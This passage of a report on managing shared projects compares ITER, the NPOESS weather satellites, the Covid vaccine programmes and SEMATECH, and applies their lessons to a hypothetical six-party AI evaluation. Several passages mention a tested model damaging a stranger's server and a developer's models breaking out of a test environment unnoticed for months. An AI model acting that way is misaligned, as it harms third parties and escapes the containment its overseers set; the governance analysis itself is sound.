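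None of this repairs the damage to the stranger's server. The parties could agree before the first run that one of them will pay for such damage immediately and recover the others' shares later, so the victim does not have to wait for six organisations to finish their review.

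## Control over money and contributions: ITER and the US weather satellites

If a model in the six-party evaluation damages a stranger's server, the owner can telephone the victim on her own authority, but she can pay for repairs only if the parties have given her money. Most other problems also take money to fix. The contractor will want to be paid for rebuilding a faulty network, and a developer that has to prepare its model again will ask who will pay for the work. Members of a joint project usually keep their own budgets, so a leader without money has to persuade them to pay each time.

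Two large public projects had this problem. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France. NPOESS, the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System, was meant to give the United States one set of weather satellites for civilian and military use. ITER's members eventually gave their leader more control, while the White House broke up NPOESS.

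### Five levers

A common fund gives the leader the most direct control. The members pay into one account, and the leader spends the money on things the whole project needs, such as a test network or an assembly hall. A contractor paid from the fund has one customer instead of six. Members tend to keep such funds small because the money doesn't go to their own staff and suppliers. Paying in instalments also lets them keep more power over the leader, since they can stop paying when they dislike what she finds.

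A reserve is money that the leader can spend on problems nobody predicted. It works best when the members share it. Suppose six parties each have a planned budget, and their actual costs are independent and normally distributed around it, with a standard deviation of £100,000. To have an 80% chance of staying within its budget, each party needs a reserve of about £84,000, or £505,000 for all six. The chance that all six have enough is still only 0.8^6, or 26%. A shared reserve has to cover only the variation in the total cost, which has a standard deviation of √6 × £100,000, or about £245,000. A shared reserve of £206,000 is therefore enough for an 80% chance of covering everyone.

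To achieve the saving, parties that spend less than planned must pass the difference to those that spend more, and few would do this without a common fund. The saving also shrinks if one event, such as a delay to a model, raises everyone's costs at once.

When members contribute in kind, with equipment, staff or work instead of money, the leader can refuse to credit a contribution until it passes a check. This gives her a lot of power over a supplier she can replace, but much less over a member that is the only one making a part, because refusing the part delays the whole project.

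Control of design changes matters because a change that improves one party's work often raises another's costs. If an institute rewrites its exercises a week before a test, the contractor may have to rebuild the network. A leader who controls changes can refuse the new exercises, or accept them and decide who pays. This is easier if she has a reserve fund, because a party that has to redo its work will reasonably ask for compensation.

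The right to stop work protects budgets as well as bystanders, because a leader can use it to halt a failing task before it uses up the money for everything else. But stopping is expensive, because staff still need their salaries while they wait, and a supplier may have moved its best engineers elsewhere by the time work resumes.

### How ITER's members pay

ITER's members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They want to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can release much more heat than it takes to keep the fuel hot. The European Union, as host, bears about 45% of the construction cost, and the other six about 9% each.

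ITER's members contribute mostly in kind. The ITER Organization, the central body in France, specifies a component, and a member agrees to supply it. The member's domestic agency spends the member's own money and answers to its own government or governments. It invites bids, hires a company and supervises the manufacturing. Staff in France then assemble the parts into one machine.

The members had good reasons to choose this system. Bernard Bigot, who became ITER's director-general in 2015, wrote in an article carried by IFPiLM, a Polish fusion institute, that it spreads contracts widely, creates jobs and trains specialists in every member state. But he thought that the disadvantages had come to outweigh these benefits.

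One cause is the way ITER credits contributions. Each component earns its supplier a fixed credit, whatever it costs to make. If the central body changes the design, the domestic agency may have to find the extra money in a budget that its government approved for something else. It then makes sense for the agency to delay, even though this holds up everyone who needs the part. For example, Europe and South Korea both make sections of the reactor's ring-shaped vacuum vessel, and the ring closes only if all the sections fit. Some discussions between the central body and the agencies lasted six years without a decision.

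According to Research Professional News (2013), a consultancy report for the European Parliament criticised "cumbersome" decision-making at Fusion for Energy, the European agency for ITER. ITER's director-general had no authority to reorganise the agency.

### The 2013 management assessment

The ITER agreement requires an independent assessment of the project's management every two years. A firm led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, carried out the third. ITER never published it in full, but Physics Today reported that the firm called the leadership "weak" and without "a sense of urgency". The firm urged the members to speed up the choice of a new director-general and criticised the central staff for failing to treat their own success as dependent on the domestic agencies' success.

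It is less clear whether Osamu Motojima, then director-general, deserved the blame. Robert Iotti, who chaired the ITER Council, the members' governing body, said that the assessment could be read as an indictment of Motojima but that some of the obstacles were outside his control, according to a press report reproduced by the blog The Dragon's Tales (2014). In slides for a December 2013 fusion meeting, Motojima (2013) asked the Council for more authority and flexibility to carry out his action plan. Like the head of safety in the earlier example, he had to explain failures in work that other organisations controlled.

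### What changed under Bigot

In February 2014, the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, according to ITER (2014). The larger changes came with Bigot's appointment in March 2015. Bigot, who had run France's atomic energy commission, accepted the post on condition that it carried full authority over the whole project. He gave the Council his action plan before his formal appointment, while he could still refuse the post.

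Under the plan, the director-general and the domestic agencies sat on an executive project board. A dispute about a component could then go to people who could make decisions for both the central body and the agency buying the component. Joint project teams dealt with problems that affected a whole system. ITER (2015) also lists a reserve fund among the reforms. The fund presumably made it easier for Bigot to order a design change, because he could offer to pay for it.

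Bigot still did not control the members' budgets. The domestic agencies remained separate bodies, and any government could contribute less. In 2014, for example, the US senator Dianne Feinstein threatened to remove $150 million for ITER from the federal budget. Bigot's "full authority" therefore covered decisions within the project, and the project depended on its seven members continuing to honour their pledge of support.

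### ITER's dates and costs

| Plan | First plasma | Full fusion | Construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch in 2006 | 2016 | – | About €5 billion |
| Before the reforms | 2020 | 2023 | At least €16 billion, by a press estimate |
| Bigot, May 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | €14–15 billion |
| 2024 baseline | Research operations begin in 2034 | 2039 | About €5 billion more than previously planned |

First plasma is the first test with superheated gas. The cost figures are only roughly comparable, because each member buys its own components in its own currency and nobody has to publish the total cost.

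Most of the five-year slip from 2020 to 2025 had probably happened before the reforms, so it would be unfair to blame them for it. The new management admitted the delay after Bigot's staff reviewed the entire schedule from the bottom up, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that he called the previous dates "totally unrealistic". Independent experts considered even 2025 ambitious.

The 2024 baseline is harder to interpret because it dropped the plan for an early first plasma in an incomplete machine. Research would instead start in 2034, with more of the equipment installed. The date for full fusion, which is easier to compare, slipped four years.

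The reforms could not have prevented some of the causes. Covid closed factories and slowed shipments. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER begin welding the vacuum vessel together, partly because it wanted more evidence about radiation protection. An executive board of ITER's own members had no power to overrule the regulator.

Defective components are a less convincing excuse. Some sections of the vacuum vessel had edges that did not match the design, and corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shield, which protects the magnets from heat. Better management might not have revealed the corrosion before the pipes leaked, but a stricter check before delivery might have kept the misshapen sections at the factory, where they would have been easier to repair. The director-general would have had to reject a member's part and accept an immediate delay to avoid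 a longer one.

Bigot died in office in May 2022, and Pietro Barabaschi succeeded him that autumn. Under Barabaschi, the project removed a section already in the reactor pit and repaired the defective parts. Engineers lowered the first repaired section into place in April 2025, but the reactor is still years from its first experiment.

### NPOESS: three agencies and one committee

The United States used to run two sets of polar-orbiting weather satellites. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Department of Commerce, ran the civilian satellites, and the Air Force ran the military ones. In May 1994 the president directed them to merge the programmes to save money.

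NOAA managed NPOESS overall and would operate the satellites, the Air Force handled the buying, and NASA contributed new technology. NOAA and the Department of Defense shared the cost. An executive committee of senior officials from the three agencies directed the program and was supposed to secure the agencies' support and money.

The Department of Defense's seat on the committee was held by its under secretary for acquisition, who also had the final say on the programme's budget, schedule and design. GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2009) found that he had never attended a meeting. He sent the Under Secretary of the Air Force instead, but did not delegate the authority to make those decisions. He could therefore overturn agreements the committee had reached in his absence.

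Agreements about the programme were blocked at least twice. The committee members agreed on the details of its cost and schedule, but the acquisition office overruled them, and renegotiation took several months. Then the Secretary of Commerce and the head of NASA signed a revised agreement between the agencies, but the under secretary refused to approve it. The dispute was about whether the under secretary had to "consult" or "coordinate" with the committee, and it took more than another year to settle.

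Other questions reached the committee too late. The agencies argued about security requirements for two years before anyone told the committee. When the committee did act, it often failed to follow up. GAO identified 18 tasks that the committee had set between March 2007 and December 2008, and could confirm that only seven had been closed.

Appointing a named person did not solve this problem. In 2006, after a cost overrun forced a review, the agencies created a program executive officer to oversee the programme and report to the committee. GAO advised the Department of Defense to keep the first officer in place until all the instruments for a demonstration satellite had arrived, but the department replaced that officer in July 2007. The department later claimed that two senior NOAA officials were limiting what the next officer could tell the committee, which both NOAA and the officer denied.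 Either way, the officer reported to a committee whose members could not make a binding decision about the budget.

### Cost growth without a reserve

GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2010) lists the estimates for the programme over seven years.

| Date of estimate | Lifetime cost | Launch of first main satellite |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | $7.0 billion | April 2009 |
| September 2004 | $8.1 billion | November 2009 |
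| June 2006 | $12.5 billion | January 2013 |
| December 2008 | $13.95 billion | January 2013 |
| June 2009 | $14.95 billion | March 2014 |

The later estimates were also for a smaller programme, because the 2006 review cut the main satellites from six to four and the instruments from 13 to nine. The estimated cost per satellite therefore rose from about $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion, although the later estimates covered more years of operation.

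Much of the increase came from one instrument, a camera called VIIRS that measures clouds and the earth's surface in visible and infrared light. Its poor workmanship and failed tests would have cost money under any form of management, but the programme had too little in reserve to absorb the cost. To pay for repairs, managers stopped work on an ozone instrument for the first main satellite, which delayed that instrument by about a year. They also expected the contractor to save money immediately by laying off spacecraft engineers, even though it would have to reassemble the team later. These choices kept the programme within its annual budget but made the satellites later and more expensive.

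The government could put pressure on the main contractor, Northrop Grumman, because part of its payment was an award for good performance. But the right to withhold payment achieves little if the government keeps paying, and SpaceNews reported testimony by the Commerce Department's inspector general that the contractor had received about 84% of the available awards.

### The 2009 review and the 2010 split

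The committee asked a group of senior space officials and executives to review the programme. In June 2009 this group, the NPOESS Independent Review Team, said that NPOESS had an "extraordinarily low probability of success" under its existing budget and management.

The team found that the agencies wanted different satellites. The Department of Defense was content with instruments no better than its old ones and would not pay for better ones. NOAA already used data from more advanced NASA research satellites, so the old standard would have been a step backwards for it. The team believed that only the White House, not the committee, could resolve this disagreement.

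The team also recommended a much larger budget. NPOESS had less than a 50% chance of staying within its existing one. The team wanted an 80% chance, with a management reserve of about 25%, and estimated the shortfall at more than $1 billion. If the agencies could not afford this, they should build less. In either case, one organisation should control the people, the budget and the contracts. The team preferred NOAA, with NASA handling procurement for it. The committee would continue, but only to discuss strategy and policy.

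In February 2010 the White House ended the joint purchase. NOAA and NASA took the satellites that cross the equator in the afternoon, and the Department of Defense took the early morning ones. All three kept sharing the ground system, which had worked well. The White House's *Restructuring the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System* (2010) attributes the programme's difficulties largely to the agencies' conflicting priorities and different ways of buying equipment.

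The split also caused problems. GAO warned that each agency might stop supporting the other's needs, and NOAA's first plans left out a space weather instrument that the joint satellites would have carried. The military programme lasted less than two years. Congress was worried about its cost and schedule and ended it in the 2012 budget, leaving $43 million of the $445 million the Air Force had requested, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

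NOAA's programme did better. SatNews' *Government Accounting Office (GAO) Indicates Improvements Are Needed in NOAA’s Mitigation Strategies* (2015) reports that the programme was within its cost and schedule limits, although GAO considered the recent growth in the cost of key components unsustainable. NOAA had also reduced what it planned to build, which makes a budget easier to meet. Its first new main satellite reached orbit in November 2017, more than eight years after the date originally planned for the first NPOESS satellite. Because one successor recovered and the other failed, the split does not clearly prove that agencies work better alone.

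### When agencies should avoid joint missions

The most direct advice against sharing a project came from a committee that Congress had asked to study joint missions. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Impediments to Interagency Collaboration on Space and Earth Science Missions* (2011) recommends that federal agencies conduct such missions independently unless at least one of these conditions holds:

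- cooperation would add significant scientific or operational value that one agency could not achieve alone;
- another agency has a unique capability that the mission needs;
- the project will pass from a research agency to an operating agency;
- there is some other compelling reason, such as building up one agency's skills.

The council's argument is partly about cost. A mission's basic cost stays the same with a partner, but the partnership adds a second management system and the work of coordination. Each partner may still pay less than it would alone. In an international project, a foreign government covers part of the bill, so the United States can save money even if the total rises. When both partners are federal agencies, the same taxpayers fund both and pay the whole increase.

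The council based this on case studies, briefings, earlier reports and its members' experience. It also observed that agencies are especially likely to seek partners for complex missions because they want to share the costs. Some of the extra expense of joint missions may therefore be due to the difficulty of the work rather than the partnership.

If agencies do collaborate, the council wants the agreement to name single points of accountability, "not committees", and to include a way to settle disputes. One agency should do the buying, and ideally one institution should control the cost, because shared costs otherwise tend to grow until there is a crisis. The partners should also decide at the start what would make them reduce or cancel the project. An agency that needs only one service from another can avoid most of these arrangements by paying for it.

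### Which levers were missing

| Lever | ITER before 2015 | ITER after the reforms | NPOESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | Small, since most contributions were in kind | Still small | Two agencies shared the cost from separate budgets |
| Reserve | None | A reserve fund | Too small for the instrument problems |
| Acceptance of contributions | Central staff could check parts but not easily replace them | Much the same | Most performance awards paid despite the overruns |
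| Design changes | Depended on the domestic agencies | Director-general, with the agencies on a joint board | Committee agreements that the Pentagon could overturn |
| Right to stop work | Limited by the agencies' own contracts | Also held by the French regulator | Pentagon acquisition chief, Congress and White House |

ITER most clearly lacked a reserve and control over design changes. The reforms supplied both to some extent while letting the members keep their budgets. NPOESS also needed a larger reserve, but more money would not have settled what the satellites were for. It lacked someone whom the joint programme could reach and who had the power to make final decisions on design and budget.

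The projects also differed in how easily they could be divided. The American agencies could split their programme by orbit, because a satellite in the morning orbit works without one in the afternoon orbit. ITER's members cannot divide a reactor in this way, so they have a stronger reason to fix a bad arrangement. But being unable to split the project also makes it harder for the director-general to threaten a member whose part is late.

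### Money and access in the six-party evaluation

The council would first ask the six parties whether they need a joint project at all. The institutes could test each developer's model separately. The main reason to share the work is that no party has all the necessary capabilities alone. The developers have the models, and the institutes may have classified knowledge of real attacks. Results from a common test would also be easier to compare. Neither reason requires the contractor to be an equal partner. The others could buy its services and leave it out of decisions about scope, so each negotiation would need one fewer signature.

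They could pay for those services from a pooled test fund. If the three developers and two institutes each contributed £240,000 before the first run, the fund would hold £1.2 million. The owner could plan to spend £960,000 and keep a quarter of that amount, £240,000, in reserve. She might be allowed to spend up to £50,000 at a time from the reserve without permission, so that she could have the network rebuilt or a third party's server repaired the same day. Any money left over should go towards the next evaluation rather than to her employer, since Holmström's result implies that she should not profit from withholding it.

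The developers would supply most of the money in this example, so outsiders might suspect them of buying a favourable report. Having the developers pay in advance, with no refunds, would help because none of them could then punish the owner by withdrawing its share. The institutes could also pay for the final analysis separately.

Giving the owner control of access to the test environment would cost much less. The contractor could build the isolation check into the network, so that no model can connect until the owner has approved the run. If a developer sends the wrong version of its model, or an institute submits an exercise that nobody has managed to solve, the owner can refuse to connect it. This lets her accept or reject contributions and stop work without controlling anybody's budget.

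She could control design changes in a similar way. The parties would settle the model versions and exercises on an agreed date. A developer that wanted to substitute a newer model after that date would pay for the repeated runs and accept that its results might miss the main report. An institute that proposed a new exercise after the date would have to persuade her to spend part of the reserve on it.

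The owner's control over access would matter to a developer only while the developer wanted to appear in the report. A developer could leave, publish its own tests and release its model. This would disrupt the evaluation less than losing a member would disrupt ITER, because the owner could finish testing the other two models and state in the report which company had withdrawn.

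## Leaders with a direct line to the top: the Covid vaccine programmes

The committee in charge of the NPOESS weather satellites repeatedly failed to get a binding decision from the one official who could approve its budget. The leaders of the American and British Covid vaccine programmes had much better access to the people above them. Both countries were vaccinating the public by mid-December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But these programmes also had a great deal of money, and their vaccines turned out to work, so their success is weak evidence that a leader with a direct line to the top can rescue almost any shared project.

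### Operation Warp Speed: two departments and two leaders

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran it jointly with the Pentagon. HHS had medical researchers and an agency that pays companies to develop drugs for emergencies. The Pentagon had buyers and logistics officers used to working on a very large scale. Their target was 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first doses by January 2021.

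Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, became chief adviser and led the scientific work, including the choice of vaccines to support. General Gustave Perna, who had commanded the Army's supply organisation, became chief operating officer and led logistics and distribution. Neither man outranked the other, and each depended on the other's work. For example, Perna's staff could not plan cold storage without knowing which of Slaoui's candidate vaccines was likely to succeed and how cold it had to stay.

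The board above them included the secretaries of the two departments, Alex Azar and Mark Esper, and White House officials. Slaoui and Perna could therefore take a problem to people who could commit both departments, instead of sending separate requests up two hierarchies. No serious dispute between the two leaders became public, so it is hard to tell how well the board would have settled one. The programme continued after President Trump suddenly dismissed Esper on 9 November 2020, the day Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine worked.

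Army contracting officers signed most of the large orders for doses, using mainly money that Congress had given to HHS. In July 2020, for instance, they ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, payable only if the regulator authorised the vaccine and the company delivered it. Neither leader signed the contracts. Slaoui was a contractor, so he could recommend a purchase but could not commit public money. Critics objected that his status exempted him from the ethics rules for federal employees.

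GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that the programme reduced its risk by choosing vaccines that work in different ways, and that companies saved time by overlapping some trial phases. HSToday reported spending of more than $10 billion on six candidates. The regulator authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. By the end of January 2021 companies had released about 64 million doses, so Warp Speed met its date for the first doses but was still far from its goal of 300 million.

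Distribution went less smoothly at first. In December 2020 more than a dozen states learned that they would receive fewer doses than Perna had forecast. He apologised publicly and explained that he had counted doses that manufacturers had produced but not yet cleared for shipping. Because he identified the mistake, the states could plan around it.

### Kate Bingham's conditions

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce began in April 2020 as a team of civil servants in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), advised by a board of outside experts. One of those experts later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that it had risked becoming "a talking shop".

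On 5 May the health secretary, Matt Hancock, asked Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invests in biotechnology, to become its chair. *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (Bingham, 2025) lists the conditions she set the next day: a clear mandate, a direct line to the prime minister, a base in BEIS with quick decisions, a dedicated budget, a six-month term, and advance approval of all communications. The Cabinet Secretary's appointment letter largely granted them. It arrived on 15 May, the day before her term began, whereas Dianne Jeans waited more than ten weeks for her appointment letter at the Synergy Programme.

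The government held no open competition for the post, which was unpaid. Bingham's husband was a Treasury minister, and she had been at university with the prime minister, Boris Johnson. Officials did examine her business interests closely. She left two boards, and her firm stopped trading shares in vaccine companies, which hurt one of its funds when those shares rose.

In her oral evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Bingham said she had wanted the line to the prime minister because the business and health departments were at odds and she expected ministers and officials to interfere. She called the line "worth its weight in gold". Yet she rarely needed to speak to Johnson, and her regular contact was with Alok Sharma, the business secretary. The line probably helped mainly because other officials knew she had it.

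Bingham could set the strategy and recommend a vaccine, but she did not control public money and could not buy one. The permanent secretary at BEIS, as accounting officer, approved each business case before it went to ministers. Ministers took the large spending decisions, and Sharma answered to Parliament for the taskforce and its funding.

The Cabinet Secretary chose Nick Elliott, a former soldier who had worked in defence procurement, as the taskforce's director general and Bingham's counterpart in Whitehall. Bingham, the chair, recruited the industry experts. Elliott assembled the civil service team and took the business cases through government, and Bingham relied on him to make her decisions legally and procedurally sound. The British arrangement was therefore closer to the American one, which had two leaders, than it first appears.

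### Four ministers in one meeting

Bingham waited months for the budget she had asked for. In June 2020 the taskforce estimated that it would need about £5 billion by the end of 2022, but the Treasury did not approve the business case until 11 September. In July she complained to a senior Treasury official, Cat Little, that the taskforce had received no money even for its daily work. Little replied that most approvals had taken 24 to 48 hours. Bingham concedes in her statement that the delay did not impede the taskforce, because it needed formal consent only for binding contracts, which came later.

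The government solved the problem of repeated approvals with a panel of four ministers from BEIS, the health department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. The panel began work on 27 August and decided on any spending above £150 million. The taskforce could approve smaller sums under delegated authority. The government had to change its normal rules for this arrangement, according to Research Professional News' *Government had to change rules and establish ministerial panel*.

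Before the panel existed, one department could question a proposal and send it back for changes, and the process could then start again at the next department. With the panel, all four ministers received the same papers and had to say yes or no in the same meeting. Bingham's ministers could commit the government on the spot. The NPOESS committee also had senior members from each agency, but the Pentagon could later overturn what they had agreed.

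The six organisations in the shared AI evaluation could copy this fairly easily. Each would name one person with the power to make commitments on its behalf, and all six would decide together whether to restart a test or pay for a large repair. The owner would still decide whether to stop the test.

How quickly a panel can decide also depends on the preparation done beforehand. In July 2020, before the British panel had met, Pfizer and BioNTech warned the taskforce that the US government planned to requisition their vaccine. Britain could protect its order only by agreeing within 24 hours to cover certain legal claims against the companies. It met the deadline because Bingham had already explained the issue to ministers, and officials had estimated the possible cost.

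### Auditing a six-month job

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) found that the government had signed contracts for 267 million doses by December 2020, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. The whole effort, including vaccination in England and contributions to global programmes, could cost up to £11.7 billion. Gareth Davies, the head of the audit office, said the government had "worked quickly and effectively" to secure access to possible vaccines.

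Bingham was much less complimentary about the audit. Davies had proposed it in July 2020, before the taskforce had signed any vaccine contracts, hoping that early scrutiny would help officials while they were still making decisions. When she objected, he postponed the start by a month. In a letter to him in January 2021, she wrote that the audit had obstructed and distracted her team at a crucial time, and that the auditors lacked specialist skills. She would have preferred them to start in November or later.

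Her complaint is partly justified, because the people answering the auditors' questions were also negotiating for scarce vaccines. But she left in December, so an audit that started in the new year would have begun after the main decision-maker had gone. The parties to a short project could reduce this conflict by agreeing at the start which records to keep, and by having the owner return to answer questions once the urgent work is over.

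Bingham preferred a review she had commissioned herself. In June 2020 she asked Sir Richard Sykes, a former head of GSK, to assess the taskforce, partly to protect it from critics inside government. He finished in July and praised the team highly. According to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*, he later succeeded her as chair. Parliament would be unwise to treat advice from an expert chosen by the person under review as independent scrutiny, even though the advice can be excellent. Bingham also faced outside questioning, including five appearances before select committees during and after her term.

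### What the two programmes shared

| | Operation Warp Speed | UK Vaccine Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | 300 million doses, the first by January 2021 | Vaccines for about 30 million high-priority people by mid-2021 |
| Early commitments | More than $10 billion for six candidates | £2.9 billion in contracts by December 2020 |
| Who could settle disputes | A board with two departmental secretaries | The prime minister, and four ministers for large purchases |
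| Leaders | Slaoui for science and Perna for operations | Bingham as chair, with Elliott leading the civil service side |
| End | No fixed date at first, but the joint structure closed at the end of 2021 | Bingham left after about six months, and the taskforce closed in September 2022 |

The measurable targets made some choices easier. Bingham's team started with about 190 possible vaccines and rejected those that would not enter clinical trials in 2020, because they would arrive too late. The team gave little weight to price, and would have needed a different list if its goal had been to find the cheapest vaccine or to favour British ones.

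But Johnson had given the taskforce three objectives, and the one that was easiest to measure went best. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the taskforce had secured vaccines for Britain but succeeded only "very modestly" in preparing the country for future pandemics. She had also left most Covid treatments out of its remit, partly because of what she called "open warfare" between the business and health departments over them. One party argued in closing submissions to the inquiry that the separate treatments programme had been slower and more bureaucratic. The taskforce therefore succeeded partly because it left a more complicated problem to other people. An owner of an AI evaluation may also need a narrow task, but somebody should still be responsible for the work she turns down.

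### Money, science and luck

The two programmes are weaker evidence than two independent successes would be, because they mostly bought the same vaccines. All six of Warp Speed's candidates were also among the seven in the British portfolio. If those vaccines had failed, both programmes would have failed, no matter how quickly their leaders could reach a minister.

In April 2020 experts told Bingham that a vaccine already in clinical trials had about a 15% chance of success, and one at an earlier stage at most 10%. Even if each of the seven British candidates had had an independent 15% chance, the chance of at least one success would have been 1 − 0.85^7, or about 68%. Roughly a third of equally well-run taskforces would therefore have ended without a successful vaccine.

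The British regulator had authorised four of the seven by the end of May 2021. On the experts' odds, the chance of four or more successes was about 1%, so the odds were probably too pessimistic, or the vaccines tended to succeed or fail together. Most of them taught the body to recognise the same protein on the virus, and earlier research on related viruses had shown scientists where to start. HIV mutates so quickly that decades of work have not produced an effective vaccine. If the coronavirus had behaved like HIV, few people would now study how Bingham ran her programme, even if she had had the same access to ministers.

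To save time, the leaders needed money they could risk losing as well as direct access to the top. Both governments paid companies to expand production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Bingham estimated that waiting for the trial results before investing in manufacturing would have added another year.

Britain had also done some of the work before she arrived. In April 2020 the outline agreement for the Oxford vaccine, which AstraZeneca was to manufacture, already provided for 100 million doses, more than a third of the 267 million that the audit office counted in December. The taskforce still had to help finalise the contract and deal with production problems. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* praises the taskforce's excellent work but also credits Britain's research base, existing networks, early funding and an innovative regulator.

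The leadership may still have mattered. The adviser who feared a talking shop saw a clear improvement once Bingham and her deputy, Clive Dix, joined. That comparison is at least between two periods in the same country, with the same virus. But the new leaders arrived with a new team and the prime minister's backing, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to Bingham herself.

### Test and Trace had a leader too

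England's NHS Test and Trace had several of the same advantages. Dido Harding, a former telecoms executive, took charge of it in May 2020 and at first reported to the prime minister and the Cabinet Secretary. The British test, trace and isolate programmes had a total budget of £37 billion, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). Yet in October 2021 the Public Accounts Committee concluded that Test and Trace had not achieved its main objective, to help break chains of infection and let people return to a more normal life.

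The Covid inquiry's verdict is more mixed. LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds* reports that scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but the country had no widespread system of testing, tracing or isolation for several months. Much of that failure came before Harding's appointment. The inquiry also found that the system was "extremely effective" once established, but it may have been judging the capacity the government eventually built, while the committee asked whether the programme had achieved its purpose.

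The two jobs were also different. The taskforce had to reach agreements with a small number of companies. Test and Trace needed laboratories, call centres and councils to work together, and then millions of people to stay at home when asked. Johnson's ability to speed up decisions in Whitehall could not make a worker with no sick pay isolate for a fortnight.

Knowledge of the work seems to have mattered at least as much as access to the top. Bingham's team included people who had developed and manufactured vaccines, and she took back the survey of candidate vaccines from a management consultancy with no specialist expertise in the subject. According to the inquiry, the early testing effort suffered because the government did not know what laboratories could already do and failed to work with local authorities that had experience of contact tracing. Better access would not have supplied that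 knowledge. For the owner of an AI evaluation, access to six chief executives would be a poor substitute for an engineer who understands the test network.

### Handing over when the structure closes

A temporary programme can borrow people whom no department would give up permanently, but it must eventually return them. In April 2021 HHS and the Pentagon agreed that HHS would take over the remaining work of Warp Speed, which the new administration had renamed. HHS took sole charge at the start of 2022. By then the programme had invested more than $30 billion, according to *Congressional watchdog warns US health agency unprepared*.

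GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) found that HHS still had problems to address. Late in 2021, most of the Pentagon's remaining duties had not been transferred to HHS, including coordinating distribution and protecting doses, according to Rappler's *Congressional watchdog warns health agency unprepared*. ExecutiveGov adds that HHS had no workforce strategy for four of the seven areas of work, and lacked the staff to continue the one that protected vaccine development from security threats. HHS had assessed its own workforce, but in GAO's view it had not dealt with the loss of military specialists. The two departments had agreed on a handover date without settling who would do each job afterwards.

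In Britain, the leaders' departure exposed a disagreement about the goals. Dix said in his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he chaired the taskforce from December 2020 to April 2021, although the government's review names only Sykes as Bingham's successor. When the leadership changed, the government was deciding whether to buy Evusheld, an AstraZeneca antibody treatment for people whose immune systems cannot respond to vaccines. The taskforce had provisionally agreed to buy a million doses and strongly supported an advance purchase.

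On 11 December Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, advised against a large order because the success of the vaccines had changed the situation. He suggested about 50,000 doses if ministers wanted to buy any. The government made no advance purchase. Bingham, who had insisted on the broader goal, was leaving by then. She later told the inquiry that cost had played a role and that the decision abandoned people whom the prime minister had asked her to protect. Whitty had not mentioned cost in his letter, and the medical benefit was uncertain at the time.

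Bingham also attributes the slow progress on future pandemics to having no one in charge of the whole effort, from research to manufacturing. She is not a neutral judge of how the government managed without her, but a leader in post for six months was poorly placed to answer for an objective that would take years. Her appointment could have specified who would take over responsibility for it.

An AI evaluation would need a similar arrangement even if it lasted only ten weeks. Anthropic discovered the earliest of its models' break-ins about seven months after it happened. If the owner of the six-party evaluation had returned to her old job by then, the parties would still need someone to hold the transcripts, with the authority to order a search of them, and to call the victim. They should name that person before the first run and keep some of the pooled money until the search is finished.

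## Leading a project among competing firms

Kate Bingham could appeal to the prime minister if two ministries obstructed her work. Rival companies have no shared superior to appeal to, and they have commercial secrets to protect. The law also limits what they can agree among themselves, even for a good cause. American chip makers faced these difficulties in the late 1980s, when they set up a research consortium called SEMATECH. Three AI developers were planning a joint body in 2026, but its leader might have to delay a member's product, which SEMATECH's leader never did.

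### SEMATECH's search for a chief executive

Fourteen US companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in 1987 because Japanese competitors were overtaking them. It was a separate coordinating body, with its own factory in Austin, Texas, set up to improve the methods and machines for making chips. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million. The Defense Department added about $100 million a year, roughly doubling the budget.

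SEMATECH's members took more than a year to find a chief executive. They needed someone whom all fourteen would trust, and most people of that standing were already running a company. A candidate would have had to leave that job for a consortium whose federal money Congress could withdraw. The chief executive also had little power, because he answered to a board drawn from the members, and any member could ignore what the consortium developed. Hiring someone from one of the larger companies might also have raised suspicions that the consortium would serve his old employer.

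Robert Noyce, who had helped with the search, took the job himself in July 1988. He had co-invented the integrated circuit and co-founded Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel. He was hardly neutral, as he was Intel's vice-chairman, but he was 60 and already rich and famous, so his rivals had little reason to think he wanted the post for personal gain. He could also telephone a member's chief executive and expect an answer, which helped because the organisation depended on members sending good engineers.

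*Building cooperation in a competitive industry* (Browning, Beyer and Shetler, 1995) describes a "moral community" at SEMATECH, in which people and companies contributed without expecting an immediate return. Noyce's decision fits that description well. His reputation did not solve every problem, though. Paul Castrucci, the former IBM executive who ran daily operations, left in 1989 after disagreements with him. When Noyce died in June 1990, William Spencer of Xerox succeeded him and SEMATECH kept going, so by then it could evidently manage without Noyce.

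### Borrowed engineers and shared problems

About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies for six to 30 months (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). An engineer who spent two years testing machines in Austin could return to her company and persuade colleagues to use the results. But her next promotion depended on that company, so she had good reason to keep its secrets while she was away. The company might also have preferred not to lend its best people.

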